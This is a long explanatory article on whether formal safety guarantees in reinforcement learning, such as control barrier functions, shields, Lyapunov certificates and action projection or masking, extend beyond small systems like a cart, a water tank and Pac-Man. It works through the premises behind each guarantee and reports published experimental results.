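# Do formal safety guarantees in reinforcement learning scale beyond toy settings?

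## What is a formal safety guarantee in reinforcement learning, and what would it mean for it to scale?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more. Errors that are harmless in a video game can be serious on a road. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) traces the discussion of risk in the field back to at least the 1990s. Some of the resulting methods carry a formal safety guarantee, which is a proof that a constraint holds under stated premises. Most of these proofs concern small systems, such as a robot on a grid of squares or a pendulum described by a handful of numbers. Whether the guarantees extend to camera input, large neural networks and walking robots depends on what exactly the proofs cover.

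### The agent and its limits

The agent is the program that makes the decisions. The state is everything about the system and its surroundings that affects what happens next, and the state dimension is the number of variables needed to describe it. An observation is what the agent receives, which may be the exact state, a noisy reading of it or a camera image. At each step the agent picks an action according to its policy, a rule that maps states or observations to actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. Reward measures progress on the task, and cost measures harm. Designers often set the cost to 1 for each unsafe step and 0 for every other step.

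A simple example is a cart on a straight track that ends at a wall. The state is the cart's distance $x$ to the wall in metres and its speed $v$ towards it. The action is an acceleration $a$ between −1 and 1 metre per second squared. The cart might receive reward for covering ground quickly, and any contact with the wall incurs a cost.

The usual way to combine the two signals is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. A CMDP adds a cost and a cost limit $d$, and the agent must maximise its expected total reward while keeping its expected total cost under $d$. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear programme solves the problem exactly when there are few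 states and the probabilities are known. In larger problems, the common approach is to multiply the cost by an adjustable weight and subtract the result from the reward. The weight rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under.

### Always, probably, or on average

Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, sort safety claims by strength. Under a hard guarantee the constraint holds at every step of every run:

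$$c(s_t, a_t) \le 0 \quad \text{for all } t$$

A probabilistic guarantee tolerates failures at a bounded rate:

$$\Pr[\,c(s_t, a_t) \le 0\,] \ge p \quad \text{for all } t$$

An expected-cost guarantee, which is what a CMDP offers, limits only the average over runs:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Brunke and colleagues place expected-cost limits on their lowest level, alongside plain penalties for bad behaviour.

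A limit on the average number of unsafe steps per run can allow both frequent brief violations and rare long ones. If the limit is one step, a cart that touches the wall for one step in every run meets it, and so does a cart that avoids the wall in 99 runs out of 100 and touches it for 100 steps in the other. According to *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022), CMDP methods often struggle for this reason to enforce a bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe region. A limit well below 1 does imply such a bound, because the chance of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of them. For example, a limit of 0.01 keeps at least 99% of runs free of unsafe steps. But many CMDPs discount later costs, so their limits restrict unsafe steps near the end of a long run much less.

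The formula above applies to each step separately. If failures were independent, a 99% guarantee per step would give a cart only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a failure.

### Where braking still works

A cart one metre from a wall and moving towards it at 10 metres per second has not yet broken any constraint, but it can no longer avoid hitting the wall. A safe system must therefore be in an acceptable state now and also be able to remain in acceptable states. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the same cart to explain this second condition.

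At full braking the cart loses 1 metre per second of speed each second, so from speed $v$ it stops after $v$ seconds. Its average speed on the way down is $v/2$, and it therefore covers $v^2/2$ metres. It stops in time if $v^2/2 \le x$, or

$$v \le \sqrt{2x}$$

The highest safe speed is 1 metre per second at half a metre from the wall, 2 metres per second at two metres, and 4 metres per second at eight metres.

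The states that satisfy this inequality form a control invariant set, because from each of them some allowed action always keeps the cart inside the set. The proof uses the margin $h = 2x - v^2$, which is zero or more exactly when the cart can still stop. The distance shrinks at rate $v$ and the speed changes at rate $a$, so $\dot h = -2v(1+a)$. Under full braking, $a = -1$, this rate is zero, so the margin never falls and the cart stops at or before the wall. A cart that is standing still or rolling away only has to start on the right side of the wall. This proof covers every distance and speed without simulating any runs.

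A function like $h$ is a certificate. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) require that the region where a certificate is non-negative lie inside the allowed states, and that every state in that region have some control that keeps the system there. This turns a claim about infinitely many possible trajectories into a condition that one can check state by state. Wang and colleagues add that the term "certificate" implies nothing about how easy the condition is to check.

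The most common certificate in the literature is the control barrier function, or CBF. It satisfies, at every state in its safe region,

$$\max_a \dot h(s, a) \ge -\alpha(h(s))$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Far from the boundary $h$ may fall quickly, close to it only slowly, and at the boundary not at all. With the simple choice $\alpha(h) = h$, the cart's acceleration must obey

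$$a \le \frac{2x - v^2}{2v} - 1$$

A cart that is 2 metres from the wall and moving at 1 metre per second may still accelerate at up to 0.5 metres per second squared. At 1.5 metres per second it must brake at 0.42 or harder, and at 2 it must brake fully. Finding a suitable $h$ is the difficult part. The distance to the wall, the obvious candidate, does not work because its rate of change is $-v$, which the current acceleration does not affect.

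A safety filter applies such an inequality. It sits between the agent and the system, checks each proposed action, and changes any action it cannot show to be safe. Wang and colleagues divide the filter into a monitor, a fallback policy and a rule for intervening. The intervention may replace the action or project it onto the nearest safe one. A related design masks unsafe actions before the agent chooses. When engineers compute the filter from a discrete model of the environment and a formal specification, they usually call it a shield. Run-time assurance is the broader engineering term for an architecture in which a simple trusted monitor can take control from a complex untrusted controller.

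Krasowski and colleagues use a short induction to prove that filtering works. The filter approves an action only if every state that could follow respects the constraint and also has an approved action, so a system that starts in a state with an approved action will always have one. The filter may reject some harmless actions, but it must never approve a harmful one.

The reachable set is every state the system can arrive at from given starting states under the allowed actions and disturbances. A cart that starts two metres from a wall, moving towards it at 1 metre per second, will one second later be between 0.5 and 1.5 metres from the wall, with a speed between 0 and 2. Those ranges describe a box that contains every reachable state but also some impossible combinations, such as 1.5 metres at speed 2. The proof can still use the box, because if it contains no unsafe state, neither does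 the reachable set inside it.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the other main family in the tutorial by Wang and colleagues, works backwards from the wall. It assigns each state a value that measures how close the system would come to danger under the best possible control. For the approaching cart this value is $x - v^2/2$, which is half of $h$, so both families give the same boundary here. In general, though, a valid CBF may mark out a smaller safe set than the largest one possible.

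### Four premises

All of this applies to an equation that models the cart, not to the physical cart. Brunke and colleagues write that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in how a problem is posed. Every guarantee of this kind depends on four premises.

The model has to cover the real system. Suppose worn brakes slow the cart at 0.8 metres per second squared instead of 1. A cart travelling at 2 metres per second, two metres from the wall, should stop in time according to the proof, but it now needs 2.5 metres and hits the wall at about 0.9 metres per second. The algebra is still correct, but the model no longer matches the cart. Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it. A conformant model avoids this problem because its error bounds are wide enough to contain everything the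 real system does. An engineer who knows only that braking lies between 0.8 and 1 must assume 0.8, which lowers the safe speed at two metres from 2 to 1.79 metres per second. Krasowski and colleagues regard provably safe methods as inapplicable where no conformant model exists.

The filter also needs an estimate of the state with a known error bound. If the distance sensor may be off by 20 centimetres, a reading of two metres could mean a true distance of 1.8 metres, and the filter has to enforce the limit for 1.8. This works only if someone can justify the 20-centimetre bound. Much of the theory takes this for granted. Brunke and colleagues assume direct, possibly noisy measurements of the state and do not address how to estimate it, while Krasowski and colleagues assume that the agent observes the full state with bounded precision.

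The check also has to be sound, meaning that it covers every state in the region, so that passing it is a proof. Suppose a rule of thumb for the cart is that its speed should never exceed its distance from the wall. Someone who tested thousands of starting points allowed by the rule within two metres of the wall would see full braking succeed every time. But the rule also permits a speed of 3 at three metres, where the cart needs 4.5 metres to stop. Hobbs and colleagues note that checking a predicted trajectory at a finite number of instants also falls short of a strict proof, because the system could exceed its limits between them, although they consider it good enough for most practical purposes. Checking at shorter intervals reduces the risk of missing a violation, but a proof requires a bound on what the system can do between checks.

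Finally, the computation has to be exact, or its error has to have a known bound. Few systems can be solved with algebra, as the cart was. For a car model with five state variables, Wang and colleagues solve the Hamilton–Jacobi equation on a grid with about 159 million points. The numerical solution approaches the true one as the grid spacing shrinks to zero, but any actual grid has a finite spacing. An approximation can still support a proof if its error falls on the cautious side, as with the box of reachable states. A trained neural network that only approximates the right function can't support a proof until someone bounds its error.

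*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists similar practical requirements for hard safety: accurate models, optimisation problems that always have a solution, and some tolerance for excessive caution. Even with a perfectly accurate model, a proof covers only the constraint that somebody wrote down. Krasowski and colleagues point out that in practice designers often weaken this constraint to "legal" safety, under which an unavoidable crash caused by another road user does not count as a violation.

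### Several ways of being large

"Does it scale?" sounds like a single question, but a system can outgrow the cart in at least five directions.

Control theorists usually mean state dimension when they talk about scale. The cart has two state variables, distance and speed. Grid methods remain practical up to about six, because the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of variables. Observation size is a separate measure. A 100-by-100-pixel image of the cart contains 10,000 numbers, but the state still has only two variables. Using a camera adds the problem of recovering those two values from the image with a known error.

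How much a network's size affects the difficulty of verification depends on the design. Hobbs and colleagues stress that a filter becomes no harder to verify as the controller behind it grows, because the filter checks only the proposed action. This no longer holds when the network is itself the certificate or when the proof has to cover the network's behaviour.

A safety guarantee that holds over a short horizon can be useless over a longer one. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) defines safe starting states as those from which the system can avoid the unsafe region for a finite horizon. A cart two metres from the wall and moving towards it at 2.2 metres per second is safe by this definition over one second, but it hits the wall after 1.28 seconds even under full braking. A control invariant set covers all future time at once.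 Methods that enclose the reachable set step by step have to repeat the calculation for each further step, and Wang and colleagues warn that the excess width of the enclosures can accumulate.

The remaining way to scale is to systems whose dynamics are less well known. The cart's equation fits on one line, but nobody can write an exact equation for a foot landing on gravel. Data can reduce the uncertainty, but where nobody can firmly bound modelling errors and disturbances, Krasowski and colleagues point to probabilistic methods, which may occasionally miss an unsafe action.

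A method can do well in one of these directions and fail in another. The cart's filter would work unchanged with a policy network of a billion parameters, but it would lose its guarantee if an unverified camera system replaced the distance sensor. Wang and colleagues recommend learned certificates for systems with many state variables, and reachability values learned by reinforcement learning for systems that users can only run as a black box. Such methods can work without a grid or without the system's equations, but training alone does not establish that the learned function meets the conditions of a certificate.

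Evaluating a claim that a guarantee "scales" therefore requires knowing what the researchers proved, what object they proved it about, and what they only assumed. For the cart, they proved that full braking preserves a margin in a model consisting of two equations in two variables. The proof assumes that the brakes decelerate the cart at 1 metre per second squared and that the sensor is accurate, which algebra on $h$ cannot test.

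## Where do the guarantees hold as stated?

The proof for the cart took a few lines of algebra. For a robot on a grid, a computer can do the equivalent by checking every state, and proofs and experiments agree most closely in settings like this. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields based on such checks into reinforcement learning, using a hot-water tank as an example.

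The tank holds up to 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to save heating energy, without knowing in advance how energy use depends on the water level. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never run dry or overflow. The valve must also stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change, to limit wear.

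### How to compute a shield

The designer first writes these rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for describing sequences of events using operators such as "always" and "next". A standard algorithm translates the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that updates its state each second based on what happens and enters an error state if a rule is broken. The tank's automaton has six working states, which record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been that way for one second, two seconds, or at least three.

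The second ingredient is a model of the tank with 100 states, one for each litre of water. It includes every change in water level that the flow limits allow. Pairing each automaton state with each water level gives 600 combinations. Alshiekh and colleagues add one state for errors and one "paradise" state, for a total of 602.

The algorithm then treats these states as positions in a game. The environment chooses the next water level from those the model permits, and the shield chooses the valve setting. The algorithm deletes every state from which the environment can force an error, then deletes any state this leaves without a safe action, and repeats until nothing changes. The remaining states form a control invariant set. The finished shield is a table listing, for each of these states, the actions certain to lead to another state in the set.

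Suppose the tank holds between 3 and 4 litres and the valve is open. If the valve were closed, no water could flow in for three seconds. Up to 3 litres could drain out in that time and leave less than 1 litre, which the automaton counts as an error. The shield therefore forbids closing the valve. It also forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres.

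The paradise state represents anything the model rules out, such as a leak that drains 5 litres per second. The game counts as won once it reaches that state, so the guarantee assumes that the environment conforms to the model and does not cover such a leak. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that, within the model, the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model exists in which taking that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards.

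The researchers tested shields on a 9-by-9 grid with walls and bombs, where the robot could not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps, and on a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent. The models matched the grids exactly. Computing the shields took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds, respectively. Breaking a rule earned a negative reward, and only unshielded robots received any. The paper plots these rewards but does not report the number of violations.

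A simulated car with a neural network policy also never crashed with a shield, while an unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. The car has four state variables, but its shield's only input is which sides of the car have a wall less than 60 pixels away. This is probably enough because the car moves 3 pixels and can turn 7.5 degrees per step, so if it heads straight for a wall, it needs only about 23 pixels to turn parallel to it. In the 2018 AAAI version, Alshiekh and colleagues added a small Pac-Man game on an 18-by-5 grid with one ghost. They computed the shield in under 7 seconds, and the shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode onwards.

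### When no action is certainly safe

A shield for the tank has to allow for every possible flow rate. In a game with several ghosts that move partly at random, the same caution could leave Pac-Man with no permitted move at all. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore replaced the yes-or-no question with a probability. They observed how each ghost moved in small mazes and turned the frequencies into a model of its behaviour. A model checker, a program that calculates what can happen in a formal model and how likely it is, then computed the risk $p(a)$ of being caught within the next ten steps after each action $a$. The shield permits the action if

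$$\delta \cdot p(a) \le p_{\min}$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the risk of the safest action and $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strict the shield is. If $\delta$ is 0.5 and the safest action carries a 2% risk, the shield permits risks up to 4%. If the safest action carries no risk, the shield permits only riskless actions. But if even the safest action carries a 60% risk, the shield permits everything, because no risk can exceed 120%.

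The rule compares actions with each other but does not limit the total risk. It also calculates $p(a)$ assuming that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices may still break the constraint with high probability. They describe a stricter shield that calculates risk under the worst later choices and applies a fixed limit to it, but this shield can leave the agent with no permitted action.

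The researchers scaled up mainly by leaving out whatever does not affect safety. A full model of the Pac-Man game has about $10^{50}$ states, mostly because it records which dots Pac-Man has already eaten. The dots do not affect whether a ghost catches him, and without them about $10^{12}$ states remain. This was still too many to handle at once, so the researchers checked many separate models of about a million states each, which covered only what could happen within ten steps. They also calculated the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results.

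| Maze | Ghosts | Model-checking runs | Computing time | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 5,912 | 584 s | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 5,841 | 1,072 s | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 51,732 | 3,681 s | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 269,426 | 19,941 s | 0% | 0% |

These results come from 300 training games per setting. In the largest maze, the shield raised the average score from −129 to 340, but ghosts still caught Pac-Man in practically every game. Jansen and colleagues explain that a ten-step horizon is too short to stop several ghosts from surrounding him. Calculating each ghost's risk separately may also have contributed, because in a corridor with a ghost at each end, Pac-Man could escape from either one alone but not from both. The theory covers only the next ten steps, so a probabilistic shield of this kind can work as designed even when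 Pac-Man loses nearly every game.

More recent work avoids the short horizon by using small worlds. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that builds shields for gridworlds and applies them while standard deep learning algorithms train. In one world with a slippery floor, the shield is based on the risk of the agent ever sliding into lava. The researchers tried safety thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, which determine how far the agent must stay from the lava. In another world, an adversary chases the agent. The shield allows no risk of capture, even by the worst possible adversary, so it does not depend on a learned model of the adversary's habits.

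### Shields for agents that cannot see everything

The shields discussed so far all directly receive the facts that matter for safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) drops this requirement. In one of its six test problems, an agent that sees only two squares in each direction must escape a faster robot. In another, a rover receives noisy information about its position and battery.

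The shield keeps a list of all the states the system could be in, given what the agent has observed and done. It permits an action only if a safe way to continue exists from every list that could result. To build the shield, the designer needs a model of which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are. The shield still keeps the agent out of forbidden states if the model includes transitions that never happen, but the guarantee no longer applies if the model omits a real one.

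Keeping track of lists is much harder than keeping track of states. A model with 37 states has about 137 billion possible lists, although only some can arise. Carr and colleagues note that finding a safe policy is EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the model. Their models had between 37 and 5,976 states, and the shields took between 2 and 167 seconds to compute.

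The agents learned with a simple algorithm called REINFORCE. Over 5,000 episodes, agents without a shield committed an average of 3,153 violations during training and 1,023 afterwards across the six problems. Agents with a shield committed none in either phase, as the theory predicts.

Carr and colleagues also tested removing the shield. When they switched it off abruptly after 1,000 episodes, agents committed 1,867 violations during training and 502 afterwards. When they phased it out gradually, the counts were 27 and 5. The agents had evidently learned to imitate most of what the shield did, but the proof covered only the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues require the shield to stay on after training, because an agent may still be making the unsafe choices that the shield has always corrected.

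Telling an agent which actions the shield permits does not replace enforcing the shield either. In a maze with hidden traps, Carr and colleagues gave an unshielded agent the list of possible states and the list of permitted actions, but it still did worse than a shielded agent that received only the basic observations. In the rover problem, though, unshielded rovers often did better when episodes were very short, because they risked running out of fuel and reached the goal in time.

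*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) proposes dividing a problem into connected submodels and computing their shields in parallel. This makes shield construction more computationally efficient, but it requires a problem that a designer can separate into parts.

The Pac-Man game, with $10^{12}$ states, is the largest model in these experiments for which a number of states is reported. Jansen and colleagues could handle it only in pieces and for ten steps at a time. Carr and colleagues' guarantee has no time limit, but their largest model is more than 100 million times smaller.

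### Learning to balance a pendulum

The angle and speed of a pendulum vary continuously, so no table can list all its states. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) defines safety for such systems through a region of attraction. If the system starts anywhere in this region, then under the current policy it stays there and returns to its balance point.

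The certificate is a Lyapunov function $v$, which is zero at the balance point and positive everywhere else, like height in a bowl. If every step from a state with $v \le c$ lowers $v$, the system never leaves that region and eventually settles at the balance point.

To check this condition, one needs to know where each step leads. Berkenkamp and colleagues start from an approximate physical model and learn its errors from measurements. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical method that attaches a margin of error to each prediction, and assume that the true dynamics lie within a suitably scaled margin at every state with probability at least $1-\delta$. From this they calculate a cautious upper bound $\bar v(x)$ on the height after the next step. They then place a grid over the state space so that every state lies within a distance $\tau$ of a grid point, and require at each grid point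 that

$$\bar v(x) < v(x) - L\tau$$

The constant $L$ limits how much the change in height can differ between nearby states. The term $L\tau$ therefore accounts for the states between grid points, so a finite number of checks is enough for a proof.

The safety margin can be large. For a one-variable system with next state $x + a$, policy $a = -x/2$ and function $v = x^2$, the formula for $L$ gives 5 between −1 and 1. With $\tau = 0.01$, $v$ must fall by more than 0.05 at each step. It falls by $0.75x^2$, so the check succeeds only where $x$ is more than about 0.26 from zero, even though the policy is stable everywhere. A grid ten times finer reduces this distance to about 0.08. Closer to zero, the proof must also assume that the designer can supply an initial policy that is already safe in some small region.

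Starting from that region, the algorithm repeatedly takes measurements at safe but informative points, updates the model, and looks for the policy with the largest region that passes the check. In simulation, Berkenkamp and colleagues used this method to train a neural network to balance a pendulum, which never fell during training. The probability $1-\delta$ applies to the whole learning process, so the risk does not add up from step to step.

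An earlier study, *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016), illustrates why the margins matter. It used a fixed policy on a simulated 150-gram pendulum. The safe region computed from a physical model with the wrong mass and friction included unsafe states. The learning method, which started within 5 degrees of upright, produced a cautious region instead. However, the experiment set the margin of error at two standard deviations throughout. If errors are normally distributed, this covers a single prediction about 95% of the time, which is weaker than covering every state at once.

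The grid also limits the method to small systems. With 100 points per variable, the pendulum's angle and speed require 10,000 checks, while a system with six variables requires a trillion. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) takes a related approach to systems with random transitions, assuming that the transition probabilities are linear in a known set of features. It uses data to enlarge a safe set, then uses the enlarged set as a shield around any learning algorithm. It too represents continuous states on a grid and needs an initial safe set. The system stays in that initial set with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ at each step, but the guarantee is only per step.

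### What these systems have in common

In each case, someone could supply a model that covered the system's behaviour or bounded its errors. This was easiest for the gridworlds, where the researchers knew the rules exactly. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for such a model the main downside of shielding, and argue that it is unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the state. The learned model of the ghosts meets this requirement least well, and Jansen and colleagues kept to a short horizon partly because the model's errors accumulate over time.

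The safety mechanism also had reliable access to the state. The tank's shield reads the water level, and the pendulum's algorithm measures the state each action leads to. Alshiekh and colleagues took the shield's inputs from the simulator even in an Atari game where the agent saw only images. The shields of Carr and colleagues can work with hidden information, but only because the model specifies which observations each state can produce.

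The number of variables that affect safety, not the size of the policy, limited these methods. Adding dots to a Pac-Man maze does not make the shield harder to compute. But in a maze with 200 squares, Pac-Man and four ghosts can occupy 320 billion combinations of positions, and a fifth ghost multiplies that number by 200.

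## Which way of enforcing safe actions works best?

A safety filter can guarantee safety with any method that swaps a rejected action for a safe one. The choice of method still affects how well the agent learns, how often the filter intervenes and how much computation it needs. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three methods, which they call action replacement, action projection and action masking.

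### One unsafe proposal, three responses

Suppose a robot on a flat floor chooses an acceleration in two directions, $a_1$ and $a_2$, each between −1 and 1. In its current state, an action is safe exactly when $a_1 + a_2 \le 1$, which rules out one corner of the square of possible actions, or an eighth of its area. The policy proposes $(1, 0.6)$, which is unsafe because the sum is 1.6.

Action replacement discards the proposal and substitutes another safe action. If $\varphi(s,a) = 1$ means that the filter has verified action $a$ in state $s$, the robot executes

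$$a^{\varphi} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \varphi(s,a) = 1 \\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The replacement $\psi(s)$ can be a random safe action, such as $(-0.2, 0.5)$, or the output of a failsafe controller, such as hard braking at $(-1, -1)$.

Action projection looks for the safe action closest to the proposal:

$$a^{\varphi} = \arg\min_{\hat a} \lVert a - \hat a \rVert \quad \text{subject to } \varphi(s, \hat a) = 1$$

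In the example, this means subtracting 0.3 from both numbers, which gives $(0.7, 0.3)$. Projection often relies on a control barrier function. If the system's equations are linear in the action, the search is then a quadratic programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem.

Action masking prevents the agent from making an unsafe proposal at all. If there is a finite list of actions, the mask sets the probability of every unverified action to zero and scales up the others:

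$$\pi_m(a|s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a|s)}{\sum_{a' \text{ safe}} \pi(a'|s)}$$

For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues proposed squeezing the full range of actions into a box of safe ones. In each direction, an action between $a_{\min}$ and $a_{\max}$ becomes

$$\tilde a = (a - a_{\min})\,\frac{b_{\max} - b_{\min}}{a_{\max} - a_{\min}} + b_{\min}$$

where $b_{\min}$ and $b_{\max}$ are the edges of the box. The box must have the same centre as the full range. The largest one that fits in the example runs from −0.5 to 0.5 in both directions, so $(1, 0.6)$ becomes $(0.5, 0.3)$. The mask also halves actions that were already safe, such as $(-0.8, -0.8)$, and puts about 71% of the safe area out of reach.

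The three methods also explore differently. Projection moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe set, so the agent tries actions there unusually often. Random replacement spreads the substitutes evenly over the safe set, while masking keeps the shape of the policy's distribution. Replacement with a failsafe controller needs only one safe action per state, but masking needs a description of much of the safe set.

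### A comparison with the same safe set

Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on a pendulum with two state variables and a simulated quadrotor with six. The quadrotor flew only in a vertical plane and was subject to random disturbances within known bounds. For each system, the researchers computed one control invariant set and used it for every method.

They trained agents with five deep learning algorithms: TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO, one with continuous actions and one with a fixed list of actions. They trained each configuration ten times with different random seeds. The filtered agents committed no violations, as the proof predicts, while the unfiltered agents still committed some during training after their performance had levelled off.

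On the quadrotor, random replacement earned the most reward averaged over all five algorithms. It also changed far fewer actions than projection did. The results for individual algorithms are less clear. The table shows three algorithms' average reward in 30 test episodes after training, where values closer to zero are better.

| Algorithm | No filter | Random replacement | Failsafe replacement | Projection | Masking |
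|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.27 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

A different filter did best in each row, and the margins are mostly smaller than the standard deviations. With TD3, for example, masking scored −0.16 and random replacement −0.19, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04.

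The unfiltered discrete PPO agent earned more than any of its filtered counterparts in the table and committed no violations in the test episodes. This does not show that a filter is unnecessary, because the unfiltered TD3 and continuous PPO agents had violation rates of 0.95 and 0.94 on the same task, and only the test showed which agents would be safe.

### Problems with projection and masking

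Krasowski and colleagues do not recommend projection unless a designer already has a control barrier function or a similar formulation. Small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation problem without a solution, although in theory one always exists. The program then had to reuse an earlier solution or call a failsafe controller. Projection also tends to leave fewer safe actions at the next step, because it always picks an action at the edge of the safe set. After a few unsafe proposals in a row, this set could become very small. The researchers suggest projecting to a point slightly inside the edge instead.

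Masking worked well on the pendulum, which has only one action variable, but gave mixed results on the quadrotor. A box with a fixed centre can fit the safe actions poorly, as in the robot example. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) extends continuous masking from boxes to more flexible shapes, which could in principle let the robot use all of its safe actions, and applies it to four benchmark environments. The designer still has to describe the safe set explicitly, and the program has to compute with that description at every step.

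All three methods rely on a safety check that is hard to scale to higher-dimensional systems. Krasowski and colleagues computed the control invariant set as a zonotope, a shape defined by a centre and a list of directions in which it extends. They then converted the zonotope into a list of inequalities, one for each face, because inequalities are easy to check. A zonotope with 20 directions has at most 40 sides in two dimensions, but it can have 31,008 faces in six. The researchers write that the conversion takes too much computation for higher-dimensional systems, even though the set itself can still be computed.

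In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026) avoid this conversion by testing directly whether the zonotope of possible next states lies inside the safe zonotope, using conditions that an optimisation program can handle. But their largest test system has only six state variables.

### What the agent learns from a changed action

A learning algorithm normally records the state, the action, the reward and the next state. When a filter changes $(1, 0.6)$ to $(0.7, 0.3)$, it is no longer obvious which action belongs in the record. Krasowski and colleagues tested four options:

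- **Naive:** record the proposal $(1, 0.6)$ with the reward that the executed action earned.
- **Adaption penalty:** record the proposal, but subtract a penalty from the reward because the filter had to intervene.
- **Safe action:** record the executed action $(0.7, 0.3)$ with its reward.
- **Both:** make two records, one with the proposal and the penalty and one with the executed action.

Recording the executed action can seriously disrupt learning, even though it sounds like the most accurate option. With discrete PPO and random replacement on the quadrotor, it led to a reward of −0.42 and interventions in 82% of steps, compared with −0.13 and 2% for the naive record. PPO assumes that its training data come from its current policy, but a random replacement may be an action that the policy would almost never choose. TD3 can learn from actions chosen in other ways, and its results were almost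 the same with either option.

The penalty gave the best average results for both replacement and projection, and the fewest interventions. Under the naive record, an agent that relies on the filter can get as much reward as one that proposes safe actions itself, so without the penalty it has little incentive to change. For discrete PPO with projection, the penalty reduced interventions from 46% of steps to 2% and improved the reward from −0.34 to −0.24. But TD3 with random replacement did slightly worse with the penalty than without it.

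### Action aliasing

Projection has another drawback, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. In the robot example, projection maps the proposals $(0.8, 0.4)$, $(0.9, 0.5)$ and $(1, 0.6)$ to the same action, $(0.7, 0.3)$. All three therefore lead to the same next state and reward, so the agent cannot learn from the outcome which proposal was closest to being safe.

Many algorithms, including TD3, train a critic network that estimates how much reward will follow an action and a policy network that shifts towards actions with higher estimates. An accurate critic gives the same estimate to all three proposals. If the best action is $(0.2, 0.2)$, the policy should reduce both accelerations, but the critic's estimate is flat along the diagonal through these proposals, so it doesn't push the policy back towards the safe set.

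The designer can also make the projection the last layer of the policy. The critic then sees only safe actions, and training has to pass its signal back through the projection $\Phi$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the safe policy $\pi^{\perp}$ with respect to the network's parameters $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta \pi^{\perp}(s) = \nabla_a \Phi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \pi(s)$$

For the robot, the first factor is

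$$\nabla_a \Phi = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix turns a change of $(0.1, 0.1)$ into zero but leaves $(0.1, -0.1)$ unchanged. It has rank 1 instead of 2, so the gradient loses one of its two directions. The policy can learn to move along the edge of the safe set, but not away from it. At a corner, where several limits meet, the gradient can lose even more directions.

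Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable performance is the same whether the projection belongs to the environment or to the policy. For certain algorithms with randomised policies, such as A2C, even the individual learning steps are identical. The two designs differ for TD3, whose policy is deterministic. When the projection is part of the environment, the critic only approximates the flat region, so its errors may leave some slope for the policy to follow. When the projection is part of the policy, the gradient in the missing directions is always zero.

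The researchers tested TD3 on a pendulum, a planar quadrotor, a navigation task with obstacles, and a building's battery and heat pump. Each result covers seven training runs, and higher returns are better.

| Task | Filter in environment | Filter in policy | Filter in environment, with penalty | Filter in policy, with best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −7.5 |
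| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 |
| Building | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter in the policy did clearly worse on every task except the pendulum, and some training runs never converged. Both remedies discourage proposed actions that the projection has to move far. One adds the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions to the training loss. The other trains a second critic to predict all future penalties, and it can draw proposals into the interior of the safe set as well as to its edge. The last two columns show the best of several settings, so they somewhat overstate performance. Returns also varied widely between test episodes.

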